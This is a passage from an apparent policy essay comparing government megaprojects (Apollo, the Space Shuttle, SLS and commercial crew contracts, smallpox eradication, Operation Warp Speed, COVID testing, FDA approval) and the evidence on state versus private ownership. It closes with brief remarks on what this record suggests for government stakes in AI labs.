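Companies and universities received about nine-tenths of the money, mostly under cost-plus contracts. About 400,000 people worked on Apollo at its peak. NASA employed about 36,000 of them, including enough experienced engineers to check the contractors' work.

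Webb also catered to Congress. NASA put its new center for human spaceflight in Houston, in the home state of Vice President Johnson and Albert Thomas, whose House subcommittee controlled NASA's budget. Webb spread contracts and university grants widely, as the theory of district spending predicts. This probably raised costs, but it also helped keep Congress committed for eight years.

In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. More than a year earlier, a senior NASA manager had sent the capsule's builder, North American Aviation, a document severely criticizing its work. Congress learned of it only after the fire, when Senator Walter Mondale asked Webb about it at a hearing.

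NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and the agency canceled the last three planned Apollo landings as its funding shrank.

### What NASA promised for the Shuttle

After President Nixon rejected NASA's plans for space stations and a trip to Mars, the reusable Space Shuttle was the only large human spaceflight program the agency could hope for. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA won approval by telling the White House that one vehicle could cheaply launch all the country's military, scientific and commercial satellites, and by accepting the Pentagon's demands for a large cargo bay and a wing design that made the Shuttle harder to build.

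Nixon's budget office doubted the figures and capped development spending at $5.5 billion. NASA met the cap partly by choosing solid-fuel boosters, which cost less to develop but more to operate. Nixon himself cared more about creating jobs in key states in an election year, and about keeping Americans in space while other countries were there.

| | Promised | By the end of 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per flight | $7.7 million | More than $140 million, about seven times the promise after inflation |
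| Flights per year | 50 | 9, the most in any year |
| Days to prepare a Shuttle for its next flight | 10 | 67 |

Pielke (2011) estimated that the program had cost $192 billion in 2010 dollars, or about $1.5 billion for each of its first 131 flights.

Shuttle development ran only 15 percent over the estimate. NASA stayed close to that estimate, which the White House was watching, by accepting higher costs later, as the managers of Hanford had done with nuclear waste. It also charged commercial customers $42 million a launch, less than a third of the actual cost, so private rocket companies had to compete with a subsidized price. President Reagan ended commercial satellite launches on the Shuttle after the *Challenger* accident.

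### Challenger and Columbia

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber seals in a booster joint had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape. Similar seals had eroded on earlier flights, but NASA treated the damage as more acceptable after each safe return.

The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. More senior NASA managers never heard about the argument. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), a presidential commission found that NASA had made the contractor prove that launching was unsafe, instead of requiring proof that it was safe. The commission also blamed pressure to fly more often,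 which had led to shortages of spare parts and rushed training.

*Columbia* broke up on February 1, 2003, 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing seven more people. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. NASA had seen foam hit Shuttles for years. When a large piece damaged a booster in October 2002, managers classified the problem as less serious than before and kept flying. During *Columbia*'s last flight, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

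Efforts to control NASA's spending contributed to the pressure on *Columbia*'s managers. The International Space Station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House had said it would not expand the station beyond a basic version unless NASA met its cost and schedule targets. NASA set February 19, 2004, as the launch date for a key part and sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quotes the board's chairman as saying every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while ordinary workers all said there was a lot.

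The White House's attempt to harden a soft budget constraint also made a late launch the failure everyone would notice. Meanwhile, the Shuttle's budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. The board said there was no straightforward answer to whether these cuts had made the Shuttle unsafe, but it thought the program was operating with too little margin.

The Challenger and Columbia accidents both happened in public, and independent investigators published detailed findings within months. But the Columbia board found that faults identified in 1986 were still present in 2003. The Challenger commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office but left each spaceflight center's safety staff reporting to that center's director. Public scrutiny exposed the problem but gave no one new power to stop a launch.

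### A rocket written into law

In 2010, President Obama proposed canceling NASA's next Moon program, which was late and short of money. Congress responded with a law that required NASA to build a large new rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and to continue work on the Orion crew capsule. NASA had to use existing contracts, workers and Shuttle parts where practicable, and to have the rocket ready by the end of 2016. Senators from states with Shuttle work, including Alabama, Florida, Texas and Utah, were among the law's main supporters, and critics nicknamed the rocket the "Senate Launch System". Reusing proven engines made some engineering sense, but the law largely ruled out an open competition between designs.

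SLS first flew in November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. NASA's Office of Inspector General (NASA OIG 2023) reported that the launch was nearly four years late and that the rocket accounted for $23.8 billion of the $93 billion that the Artemis Moon program was likely to cost through 2025.

The NASA Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions* (2021) estimated that each of the first four launches would cost $4.1 billion, excluding development. The rocket accounts for $2.2 billion of this, Orion for $1 billion, its European-built service module for $300 million and ground systems for $568 million. The auditors said costs were high partly because NASA awarded cost-plus contracts without competition and throws away almost everything except the capsule after one flight.

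In February 2026, NASA dropped its plans for a more powerful SLS and for a station orbiting the Moon. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) then examined four of the systems that NASA had stopped or might reuse.

| System and contractor | Early contract value | Value when NASA stopped work |
|---|---|---|
| Upper stage, Boeing | $962 million | Almost $2 billion |
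| Launch tower, Bechtel | $383 million | Almost $1.6 billion |
| Adapter, Dynetics | $131 million | $353 million |
| Station module, Northrop Grumman | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion |

Congress had ordered the upper stage in 2015. NASA hired Bechtel to build the tower before it had settled the upper stage's requirements, and Bechtel underestimated the work. The contract was cost-plus, so NASA had to pay the overrun. NASA's main way to press Bechtel to improve was a performance fee, and the auditors questioned nearly $6 million of the fees NASA had paid.

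In April 2026, Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon. NASA (2026) plans to send four more into low Earth orbit in 2027 on Artemis III to test systems for later landings, but it had set no firm date by late October (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*). NASA will wait for tests before choosing between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, both private companies, according to *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (CBS News, 2026).

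### Repaying costs or paying a price

A contract's terms determine how much a supplier gains by saving money. Suppose that the work costs *C*, and the buyer repays a share *s* of the cost and adds a fixed sum *F*. The supplier's profit is

*F* − (1 − *s*) × *C*

Under a cost-plus contract, *s* is 1, so the profit is *F* whatever the work costs. Under a fixed-price contract, *s* is 0, so the supplier keeps every dollar it saves and loses every dollar it overspends. If *s* is 0.5, the two sides split savings and overruns equally.

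Suppose a company could save $50 million by closing a redundant factory, but its managers would accept the disruption only for a gain of at least $10 million. They would close the factory under the fixed-price contract and keep it open under the cost-plus one. They might also prefer to keep it open because a member of Congress wants the jobs.

Fixed prices work badly when nobody knows what the job involves. Suppose a new spacecraft is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $3 billion. At a price of $2.2 billion, the supplier would make $200 million on average but have a 50% chance of losing $800 million. Such a loss could bankrupt a small company or tempt it to skimp on work that the contract doesn't specify. If the buyer urgently needed the spacecraft, it might have to pay more than the agreed price.

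NASA ordered Northrop Grumman's station module before it had fully defined the station's requirements, then agreed to a fixed price in 2021. NASA set a launch date that its own analyses gave less than a 1 percent chance of meeting. In 2024, it changed the contract to cost-plus, and the contract's value rose from $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion.

### Cargo and crew

In 2006, NASA began paying companies to develop rockets and capsules that could carry cargo to the space station. Edgar Zapata, a NASA cost analyst, describes the method in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*. NASA specified what it wanted delivered, left most of the design to the companies and paid fixed sums as they reached milestones. The companies invested their own money, owned the vehicles and could sell launches to other customers. NASA paid SpaceX $396 million for development, and the company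 put in $454 million.

NASA was also willing to let a supplier fail. One of its first two partners, Rocketplane Kistler, couldn't raise enough private money, so NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million and used the remaining funds to bring in another company.

NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) estimates what SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost under different approaches. It gives two sets of figures because officials corrected their information about the rocket after visiting SpaceX.

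| Estimate, in 2010 dollars | First version | After the visit |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's traditional approach, cost-plus | $3.98 billion | $1.38 billion |
| More commercial approach | $1.70 billion, cost-plus | $443 million, fixed-price |

SpaceX spent about $300 million on Falcon 9, plus $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1, which contributed to it. NASA verified these figures. The corrected estimate suggests that SpaceX was about three and a half times cheaper. Enthusiasts often say ten times, because they compare SpaceX's spending with the first estimate of almost $4 billion.

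Even the corrected estimates aren't fully comparable, because the cost-plus figure includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, program support and contingencies, which the fixed-price figure leaves out. Without them, the cost-plus estimate would be $900 million, about twice the fixed-price one. The model also assumes that a fixed-price project has stable requirements, less oversight and a more efficient team, so its estimates aren't evidence that the contract type causes these conditions. SpaceX credited its small workforce for its low costs, and it did much of the work itself because it estimated that each dollar sent to a subcontractor cost $3 to $5 in total.

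Deliveries also became cheaper. Zapata calculated that carrying a kilogram of cargo to the station cost NASA about $89,000 with SpaceX and $135,000 with its other supplier, compared with about $272,000 on the Shuttle. He counted failed launches as delivering nothing.

NASA used a similar fixed-price method to buy flights for astronauts. In 2014 it awarded contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. SpaceX's Crew Dragon carried its first astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner failed to reach the station on its first uncrewed test in 2019, partly because its clock was wrong. When it carried two astronauts there in 2024, several thrusters failed, so NASA brought the capsule back empty. The astronauts came home on a Crew Dragon after nine months instead of the planned stay of about eight days.

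SpaceNews reports that NASA's auditors put the price of a seat at about $55 million on Crew Dragon and $90 million on Starliner. Boeing has lost about $2 billion on Starliner, but the auditors found in 2019 that NASA had agreed to pay the company $287 million on top of the fixed price, mainly to avoid a gap in flights.

### Contracts, competition and dependence

Boeing did poor work on both the SLS upper stage and Starliner. Taxpayers covered the upper stage's overruns, while Boeing's shareholders covered most of Starliner's because that contract had a fixed price. NASA could still fly astronauts despite Starliner's problems because it had also hired SpaceX. Since a private company built both vehicles, the contrast is mainly between kinds of contract and degrees of competition, rather than between state and private ownership.

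Differences in the rockets' missions also explain some of the gap. SLS can send a crew capsule to the Moon on a single launch, while Falcon 9 was built for the easier job of reaching low Earth orbit, which rockets had been doing for half a century. SpaceX could also spread Falcon 9's costs over many satellite customers, while NASA is the only customer for SLS.

NASA's money and expertise made SpaceX's success possible. SpaceX was close to running out of money when it won a $1.6 billion cargo contract in December 2008. It developed Dragon's heat shield from a NASA material, with help from NASA engineers. NASA also had staff who could judge whether a capsule was safe for astronauts, so a government without such staff might not get the same results from fixed-price contracts.

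SpaceX has done so well that NASA now depends on it. An article quoted in *Reusable rockets are here, so why is NASA paying more*, an online discussion, reports that the average price of Falcon 9 launches for NASA has barely fallen, from $107 million over the past decade to $103 million for future launches, although SpaceX now reuses its boosters. Its main American rival, United Launch Alliance, had not won a contract from NASA's launch services program since 2019. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts, but he withdrew the threat within hours.

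Congress contributed to this dependence. NASA had wanted competing companies to develop the Moon lander, but in 2021 it chose only SpaceX after receiving $2.5 billion less than it had requested. Two years later it awarded Blue Origin a $3.4 billion contract for a second lander.

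## The record of public health programs

In 2020, the American and British governments had to obtain COVID-19 vaccines and set up testing. Both did far better with vaccines than with testing, although the same politicians were in charge of the two tasks. Older programs, beginning with the campaign against smallpox, help explain why.

### Smallpox and malaria

The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox in January 1967, when the disease was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The organization aimed to eradicate smallpox within ten years and missed that target by less than ten months. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, fell ill in October 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the countries where smallpox was still spreading paid two-thirds of that. The United States alone had been spending about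 $150 million a year to keep the disease out.

WHO first planned to vaccinate at least 80 percent of people against smallpox. If each patient would infect five others in a population without immunity, vaccinating a share *v* of people cuts that number to 5 × (1 − *v*), which falls below one when *v* passes 0.8. But vaccinators often missed the same poor or crowded neighborhoods, so outbreaks continued even in places that had met the target. In December 1966, the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine in eastern Nigeria, so he decided to find each patient and vaccinate only the people nearby. This worked because patients spread smallpox mainly after their rash appears, and the vaccine protects people even when given a few days after exposure. The disease disappeared from the region when fewer than half of its people had been vaccinated.

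The new method depended on honest reporting. In India, health officials who reported many cases could expect blame, so they reported few. The campaign sent workers from house to house and offered cash rewards to anyone who reported a patient. During a severe epidemic in 1974, the health minister of the state of Bihar wanted to return to mass vaccination. A local doctor objected that when one house is on fire, villagers don't pour water on all the others. The minister gave the new method another month, and India had its last homegrown case the following year.

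WHO's campaign against malaria went much worse than its campaign against smallpox. It began in 1955 and relied mainly on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT, following a detailed standard plan. Annual cases in India fell from about 75 million to about 100,000 in the 1960s, but then mosquitoes became resistant, spraying lapsed, and cases climbed above 6 million by 1976. WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. Malaria was harder to eradicate than smallpox because people can carry it without symptoms and no vaccine existed, but smallpox managers also had more freedom to drop a method that wasn't working.

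### Paying for vaccines before they worked

Operation Warp Speed, which the US health and defense departments launched in May 2020, paid private companies to develop and make COVID-19 vaccines. Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the program chose six candidates that used a mix of technologies, so that one scientific setback wouldn't rule them all out. Companies overlapped trial phases that normally run one after another, and the government signed production contracts for all six candidates between July and November 2020, before regulators had authorized any of them.

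A company would rarely take that risk alone. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion to prepare and a vaccine has a one-in-five chance of passing its trials. Preparing the factory before the results come in wastes $800 million on average but makes a successful vaccine available four months sooner. If those months are worth $2 billion to the company, its average gain is $400 million, less than the average waste, so it waits. If each month of the pandemic costs the country $50 billion, the country's average gain is $40 billion, so the government should pay for the factory.

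Pfizer took no development money and agreed to deliver 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if its vaccine was authorized. Moderna, a much smaller company, received about $955 million for development and then $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. The program's budget reached about $18 billion by October.

U.S. regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, 2020, less than seven months after the program began, and Moderna's a week later. They authorized Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022, but never authorized AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's. If the government had backed only Sanofi, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, it would have had no authorized vaccine.

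Operation Warp Speed did worse where it had less duplication. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca both relied on a Baltimore factory owned by Emergent BioSolutions, which had long experience winning federal contracts. An ingredient mix-up there ruined up to 15 million doses in early 2021, and congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses had to be destroyed because of poor quality control. The federal government also left most of the vaccinating to states that had little money for it. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose by then.

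Britain's Vaccine Taskforce worked in much the same way. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies, led it and reported directly to the prime minister. According to the National Audit Office, by December 2020 the government had binding agreements with five suppliers for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It had paid £914 million of this up front and couldn't recover that money if the vaccines failed. Vaccinations began on December 8. In a joint report in 2021, two House of Commons committees praised the program highly but severely criticized much of the rest of Britain's pandemic response.

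### One test and no substitute

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, usually develops the first test for a new disease. In January 2020, it gave the job of developing a COVID-19 test to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a yearly budget of $200,000 to $300,000. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) reports that the lead scientist asked for about 20 experienced people and got about 13, some of them part-time, while other parts of the CDC were trying to keep their own teams together.

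The laboratory also needed viral material to check that the test worked. Outside manufacturers couldn't start for at least two weeks, so the laboratory insisted that another CDC laboratory make this material at the same time as the test's chemicals. That second laboratory normally kept the two jobs apart to avoid contamination. Staff used four different versions of the quality control procedure, and the CDC shipped kits before finishing its quality checks. The inspector general couldn't establish why the kits failed, but CDC scientists later blamed contamination and a possible design flaw.

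On February 10, ten public health laboratories reported that the CDC test kits they had received days earlier didn't work properly. Two days later, the number was 26. The CDC replaced the kits by February 28. No other test in the country had authorization until February 29.

Hospital and university laboratories normally develop tests for their own use without seeking authorization from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices. Emergency powers are meant to speed up access to medical products, but *Proposal for a national diagnostics action plan for the United States* describes how the emergency rules required every test developer to seek authorization, which slowed these laboratories down. In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, Florida health officials recall a warning that using tests the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention hadn't approved would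 endanger their federal funding. One said that they "sat on [their] hands" for most of February.

HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) reports that FDA officials assumed dozens of public health laboratories were using the CDC test, and learned on February 21, 2020 that only seven were. Many laboratories hadn't realized that they could apply for authorization themselves. Test developers also faced obstacles besides the rules. In the inspector general's survey, 173 of 226 had difficulty getting material to check their tests.

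On February 29, the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before it reviewed their tests. By May 11, 245 laboratories had told the agency they were doing so. Its policy on antibody tests, which detect past infection, was even looser and let companies sell them without FDA review. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on sale. Some were poor, and the agency tightened its rules in May, having been first too strict and then too lax within three months.

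South Korea's government handled the same task much better. On January 27, its officials asked roughly 20 companies to develop tests and approved the first one a week later. By the end of February, the country was testing thousands of people a day.

### Why England's tracing program disappointed

NHS Test and Trace, which England set up in May 2020, had far more money than the CDC's laboratory. The National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021) found that it spent £13.5 billion of a £22.2 billion budget in its first financial year and signed 964 contracts with public and private organizations. Its laboratories used 45 percent of their capacity on average between November 2020 and April 2021. Its telephone tracers spent between 11 and 49 percent of their paid time working. It distributed 691 million rapid tests in England, but people registered the results of only 96 million.

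Some parts of England's test and trace program improved. According to ICAEW's *Test and trace in England falls short despite £22bn budget* (2020), it had reached 66 percent of close contacts by early November 2020, below the 80 percent minimum that scientists had advised. From December, it reported reaching at least 84 percent. But these figures cover only the contacts it knew about. Surveys suggested that most people with symptoms never asked for a test, and that only 43 percent of those with symptoms fully isolated.

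The program's own model estimated that testing, tracing and isolation together cut the spread of the virus by 18 to 33 percent in October 2020. Most of that reduction came from people staying home when they felt ill, which many would have done anyway. In March 2021, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said that the program had not shown that it made a measurable difference.

The program left 39 percent of its budget unspent because demand was lower than planned and it negotiated lower prices. That makes it poor evidence for Niskanen's theory that agencies seek the largest possible budgets. It better supports the view that governments struggle to hire quickly. Consultants still made up 45 percent of its central staff in April 2021, partly because civil service pay was too low to attract people with the right skills.

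| Program | Could managers measure success? | Alternatives if one approach failed | Departures from normal procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes | Other vaccine makers and a new strategy | Dropped mass vaccination where it wasn't working |
| Malaria | Yes | Few besides DDT | Few |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Six vaccines | Overlapped trials and produced early |
| Vaccine Taskforce | Yes | Several vaccines | Paid before trials ended |
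| CDC test | Yes | None until February 29 | Shipped before quality checks ended |
| Test and Trace | Hardly | Many contractors | Awarded contracts without competition |

The three successes had a clear target, several options and room to depart from normal procedure. Each failure lacked at least one of these or misused it. Departing from procedure helped only when the important check stayed in place. The companies in Operation Warp Speed overlapped their trials but still had to show in tens of thousands of volunteers that their vaccines worked, while the CDC skipped the check that would have revealed its faulty kits. These six cases were chosen because their outcomes are known, so they can suggest an explanation but can't prove it. The vaccine programs also had an advantage, since a vaccine's effect on volunteers is much easier to measure than the effect of a phone call asking someone to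 stay home.

### Drug approval and the reputation of the FDA

Critics often say regulators approve drugs slowly because they are blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. In an early estimate of the harm from strict approval rules, published in 1973, Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell from about 41 to 16 after a 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. But some of the drugs that were never introduced may have been useless, and the number of new drugs also fell in other countries.

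Better evidence comes from the 1992 law that made companies pay fees toward FDA reviews. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and accepted deadlines, and typical approval times roughly halved. In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most about 56,000 years had been lost to drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is 2.5 times that loss, so the earlier delays had harmed patients. But the law didn't change whom the public would blame for a bad drug, so much of the delay may have come from a shortage of reviewers rather than fear of blame.

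In a rival account, *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter argued that the FDA's power rests on its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies, patients and legislators, and that its officials act to protect that reputation. They can gain credit by refusing a drug. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. The agency can also lose respect by being slow, as it did when AIDS activists protested in the 1980s. In earlier statistical work, Carpenter found that the agency approved drugs faster when patients had richer organizations or the disease got more press coverage.

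On this account, the industry benefits from a strict regulator. Suppose that 60 percent of new drugs work and are worth $100 to a patient, while the rest do $200 of harm, and nobody can tell them apart. A new drug is then worth 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $200, or −$20, on average, so informed patients refuse all of them. If a trusted agency keeps the bad ones off the market, patients will pay up to $100 for the others. Companies with good drugs therefore benefit from the agency's judgments only as long as people trust them.

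Concern for its reputation has sometimes helped the FDA resist politicians. In October 2020, despite White House objections, it published a standard requiring about two months of safety data on COVID-19 vaccines, which made authorization before the presidential election very unlikely. But in 2021, after patient groups had campaigned for an Alzheimer's drug, it approved the drug with the support of almost none of its scientific advisers. Carpenter's theory can explain both decisions by pointing to different audiences, so it has the weakness Green and Shapiro found in other models of politics, that it fits many outcomes after the fact. The theory does show that public opinion can change lopsided blame, and that officials aren't always rewarded for delay.

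### An accident in a company and an accident in secret

Private companies have caused public health disasters too. On April 12, 1955, scientists announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the same day the US government licensed several companies to make it. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California contained live polio virus, which caused about 40,000 mild cases of polio, paralyzed about 200 people and killed 10. Government oversight also failed. In 1954, Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the federal laboratory responsible for vaccines, had injected monkeys with samples from Cutter and seen some of them become paralyzed, but her warning didn't stop the license.

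The response was fast because the injuries were public. CDC investigators traced the cases to Cutter within days, and the company recalled its vaccine on April 27, two weeks after the first sales. The government paused all polio vaccination in May, tightened its tests and greatly expanded the laboratory that oversaw vaccines. Vaccination then resumed with other companies' vaccines. A jury later found that Cutter hadn't been negligent but still had to pay its victims.

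In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a secret military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so it had a strong reason to hide the source. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took hospital records. Two local pathologists kept tissue samples and notes. In 1992, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson began mapping where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and livestock had died farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown that way on April 2. President Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party leader in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

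Officials in Moscow hid the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax accident for 13 years and the 1957 explosion at the Mayak plutonium plant for 32. In 2014, the CDC announced within about a week that it might have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, and its director soon answered questions in Congress. All three facilities were run by governments, but the CDC had much less power to keep its mistake quiet.

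### When the politics changed

Moderna's and Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA) to instruct cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. President Trump called such vaccines a "modern-day miracle" during the pandemic, according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025). He appointed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, health secretary in his second term.

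The government awarded Moderna $176 million in July 2024 and $590 million in January 2025 for work on vaccines against bird flu and other possible pandemics, according to Fortune (2025). It canceled the larger award that May. CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna's candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines* reported that Moderna announced the cancellation together with encouraging early trial results. In August, after months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists, the health department (HHS) ended 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The projects belonged to BARDA, the agency that pays for medicines against pandemics and biological attacks and that helped fund Operation Warp Speed. HHS said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". It let some late-stage contracts finish but said it would start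 no new mRNA projects.

The department's drug regulator, the FDA, has since reached a different conclusion about flu. In early 2026, it refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, then reversed itself a week later after infectious disease experts protested. By August, it had approved the vaccine for adults aged 50 and over, though approval for the oldest group depends on further evidence, according to CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval*. The reversal fits Carpenter's account of an agency that depends on the respect of scientists.

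BARDA still backs several competitors at once. In August 2026, it gave nine teams $2.5 million each in a contest to develop drugs that work against whole families of viruses, and raised the contest's total funding to $150 million, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). So the agency can still run the kind of program that succeeded in 2020, but its political leaders have excluded the technology behind that program's two fastest vaccines.

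Private investors are unlikely to replace the lost money, because nobody buys bird flu vaccines until a pandemic starts, as KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity* explains. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body funded by governments and charities, agreed to put up to $54.3 million into the final trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine, according to Fierce Biotech's *After HHS funding was scrapped, CEPI fronts up to $54M*. That is less than a tenth of the canceled award, but it allowed development to continue. Moderna could accept the money because it was a private company with other products and possible funders. If the US government had owned the only laboratory developing mRNA vaccines, the officials who canceled the award could have closed it.

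## Does ownership make the difference, and does the record carry over to AI?

Private companies did much of the work in the nuclear, space and vaccine programs, so those programs can't show whether a state-owned organization does a job worse than a private one. Economists have studied that question mostly in airlines, railways, banks, telephone companies and utilities, where governments and private owners have run similar businesses.

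### What happens when governments sell companies

Megginson and Netter (2001), in *From State to Market*, surveyed this research and concluded that private firms are more efficient and more profitable than comparable state firms. Of the ten studies of state and private ownership they listed, eight favored private owners and one found no difference. The tenth found that Polish factories improved greatly in the early 1990s while still state-owned, after the government stopped rescuing them and let in foreign competitors.

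One of the more careful studies, which covered 23 international airlines from 1973 to 1983, estimated that moving from full state to full private ownership would raise productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year. At 1.8 points, an airline would be about 20 percent more productive after ten years than if it had stayed state-owned. A partial sale had little effect.

Megginson and Netter also reviewed 38 studies of companies that governments had sold. Three of the studies, covering 211 companies in total, compared each company's average results for the three years before the sale with those for the three years after.

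| Measure (average) | Before the sale | After the sale | Companies where it rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of sales | 8.6% | 12.6% | 68% |
| Sales per employee (year of sale = 1) | 0.97 | 1.16 | 82% |
| Investment as a share of sales | 14.1% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Total sales (year of sale = 1) | 0.94 | 1.72 | 80% |
| Employees | 22,936 | 23,222 | 50% |

Comparing a company's performance before and after privatization can make privatization look more effective than it is. Governments tend to sell their healthiest companies first, and a growing economy raises sales whoever the owner is. In Chile, output and employment seemed to rise at 22 privatized companies, but the gains were no longer statistically significant once researchers adjusted for changes at other Chilean companies in the same years. Megginson and Netter acknowledge the problem but reply that the study with the best controls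 for it, covering 506 manufacturers in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, still found that privatized firms did better, mainly when outsiders bought them.

Few of the studies checked whether higher profits came from companies using market power to raise prices. After Britain broke up and sold its state electricity generator, costs fell, but producers and shareholders gained more than the total savings, so consumers and the government lost. In Mexico, by contrast, profitability at 218 former state companies rose by 24 percentage points, and researchers attributed only 5 percent of the improvement to higher prices, 31 percent to savings at the expense of laid-off workers, and 64 percent to higher productivity.

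Mühlenkamp (2013), in *From State to Market Revisited*, objected that profit is the wrong measure for a state company, because one that deliberately keeps prices low will look like it is failing. Mühlenkamp counted the results in earlier reviews, which together cover about 250 studies. Some of those counts are below, but the rows aren't independent because the reviews share many studies.

| Studies covered | Private better | No clear difference | State better |
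|---|---|---|---|
| 153 studies using many measures | 104 | 35 | 14 |
| 68 studies of productivity and cost only | 21 | 26 | 21 |
| 35 studies of waste collection and water | 8 | 21 | 6 |
| 16 studies of fully competitive markets | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 studies of markets without competition | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The private advantage mostly disappears when researchers measure cost instead of profit, and it is much weaker where companies face no competition. Frontier AI is competitive today, so the fourth row is the best guide to what would happen if the government took over one lab and left its rivals in business. The last row is closer to a choice between a centralized project and a private monopoly, and its studies are almost evenly divided. But those studies don't measure what society loses when several competitors become one.

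The nearest precedent for government shareholdings in AI labs dates from the Second World War. The US government seized German and Japanese shares in 17 American companies and held between 35 and 100 percent of their stock for up to 23 years. Researchers could compare five of these companies with private competitors and found no significant difference in performance. The government had behaved as a passive investor, and the companies faced competition. The sample is small, but the result supports proposals like Kalash's for a public stake without control. It is not evidence that companies would perform as well if officials used the stake to keep an unprofitable plant open, as the Trump administration did at U.S. Steel.

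### Two Canadian railways

Canada had two national railways for most of the twentieth century, the state-owned Canadian National (CN) and the private Canadian Pacific (CP), which competed for traffic under the same rules. Caves and Christensen (1980), in *The Relative Efficiency of Public and Private Firms in a Competitive Environment*, compared how much traffic each carried for a given quantity of labor, fuel, equipment and other inputs. They found no evidence that the state railway was less productive, and they credited competition with overcoming any tendency toward waste.

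They estimated that productivity grew by 3.1 percent a year at CN and 2.7 percent at CP between 1956 and 1975. Roy and Cofsky (1985) extended the comparison to 1981 in *An Empirical Investigation for Canadian Class I Railways of Both Performance* and found no significant difference between the two railways.

Later evidence is less favorable to state ownership. Megginson and Netter describe a study that found CN was much less productive than CP from 1981 to 1991, caught up between 1992 and 1995 as the government prepared to sell it, and then pulled ahead. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of the Privatization of Canadian National Railway* (Boardman, Laurin and colleagues, 2009) uses CP's costs to estimate what would have happened without the 1995 sale, and puts the gain to society at between $4 billion and $15 billion in 1992 dollars. The government received almost half of the gain and CN's shareholders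 most of the rest.

However, Uguccioni (2016), in *Firm-level Total Factor Productivity Growth*, found that CN outperformed CP by as much before the sale as after it. This doesn't prove that ownership made no difference, because the years before the sale include the period when CN's managers were preparing for private shareholders. The prospect of a sale may already have changed how they worked.

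The railways also show how hard it is to rule out market power. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Is it time to renationalize the CN rail network in Canada?* argues that freight rates rarely fall after a large increase, even in a recession. The railways' trade association replies that Canada has some of the lowest rates in the world, but the two sides measure rates differently.

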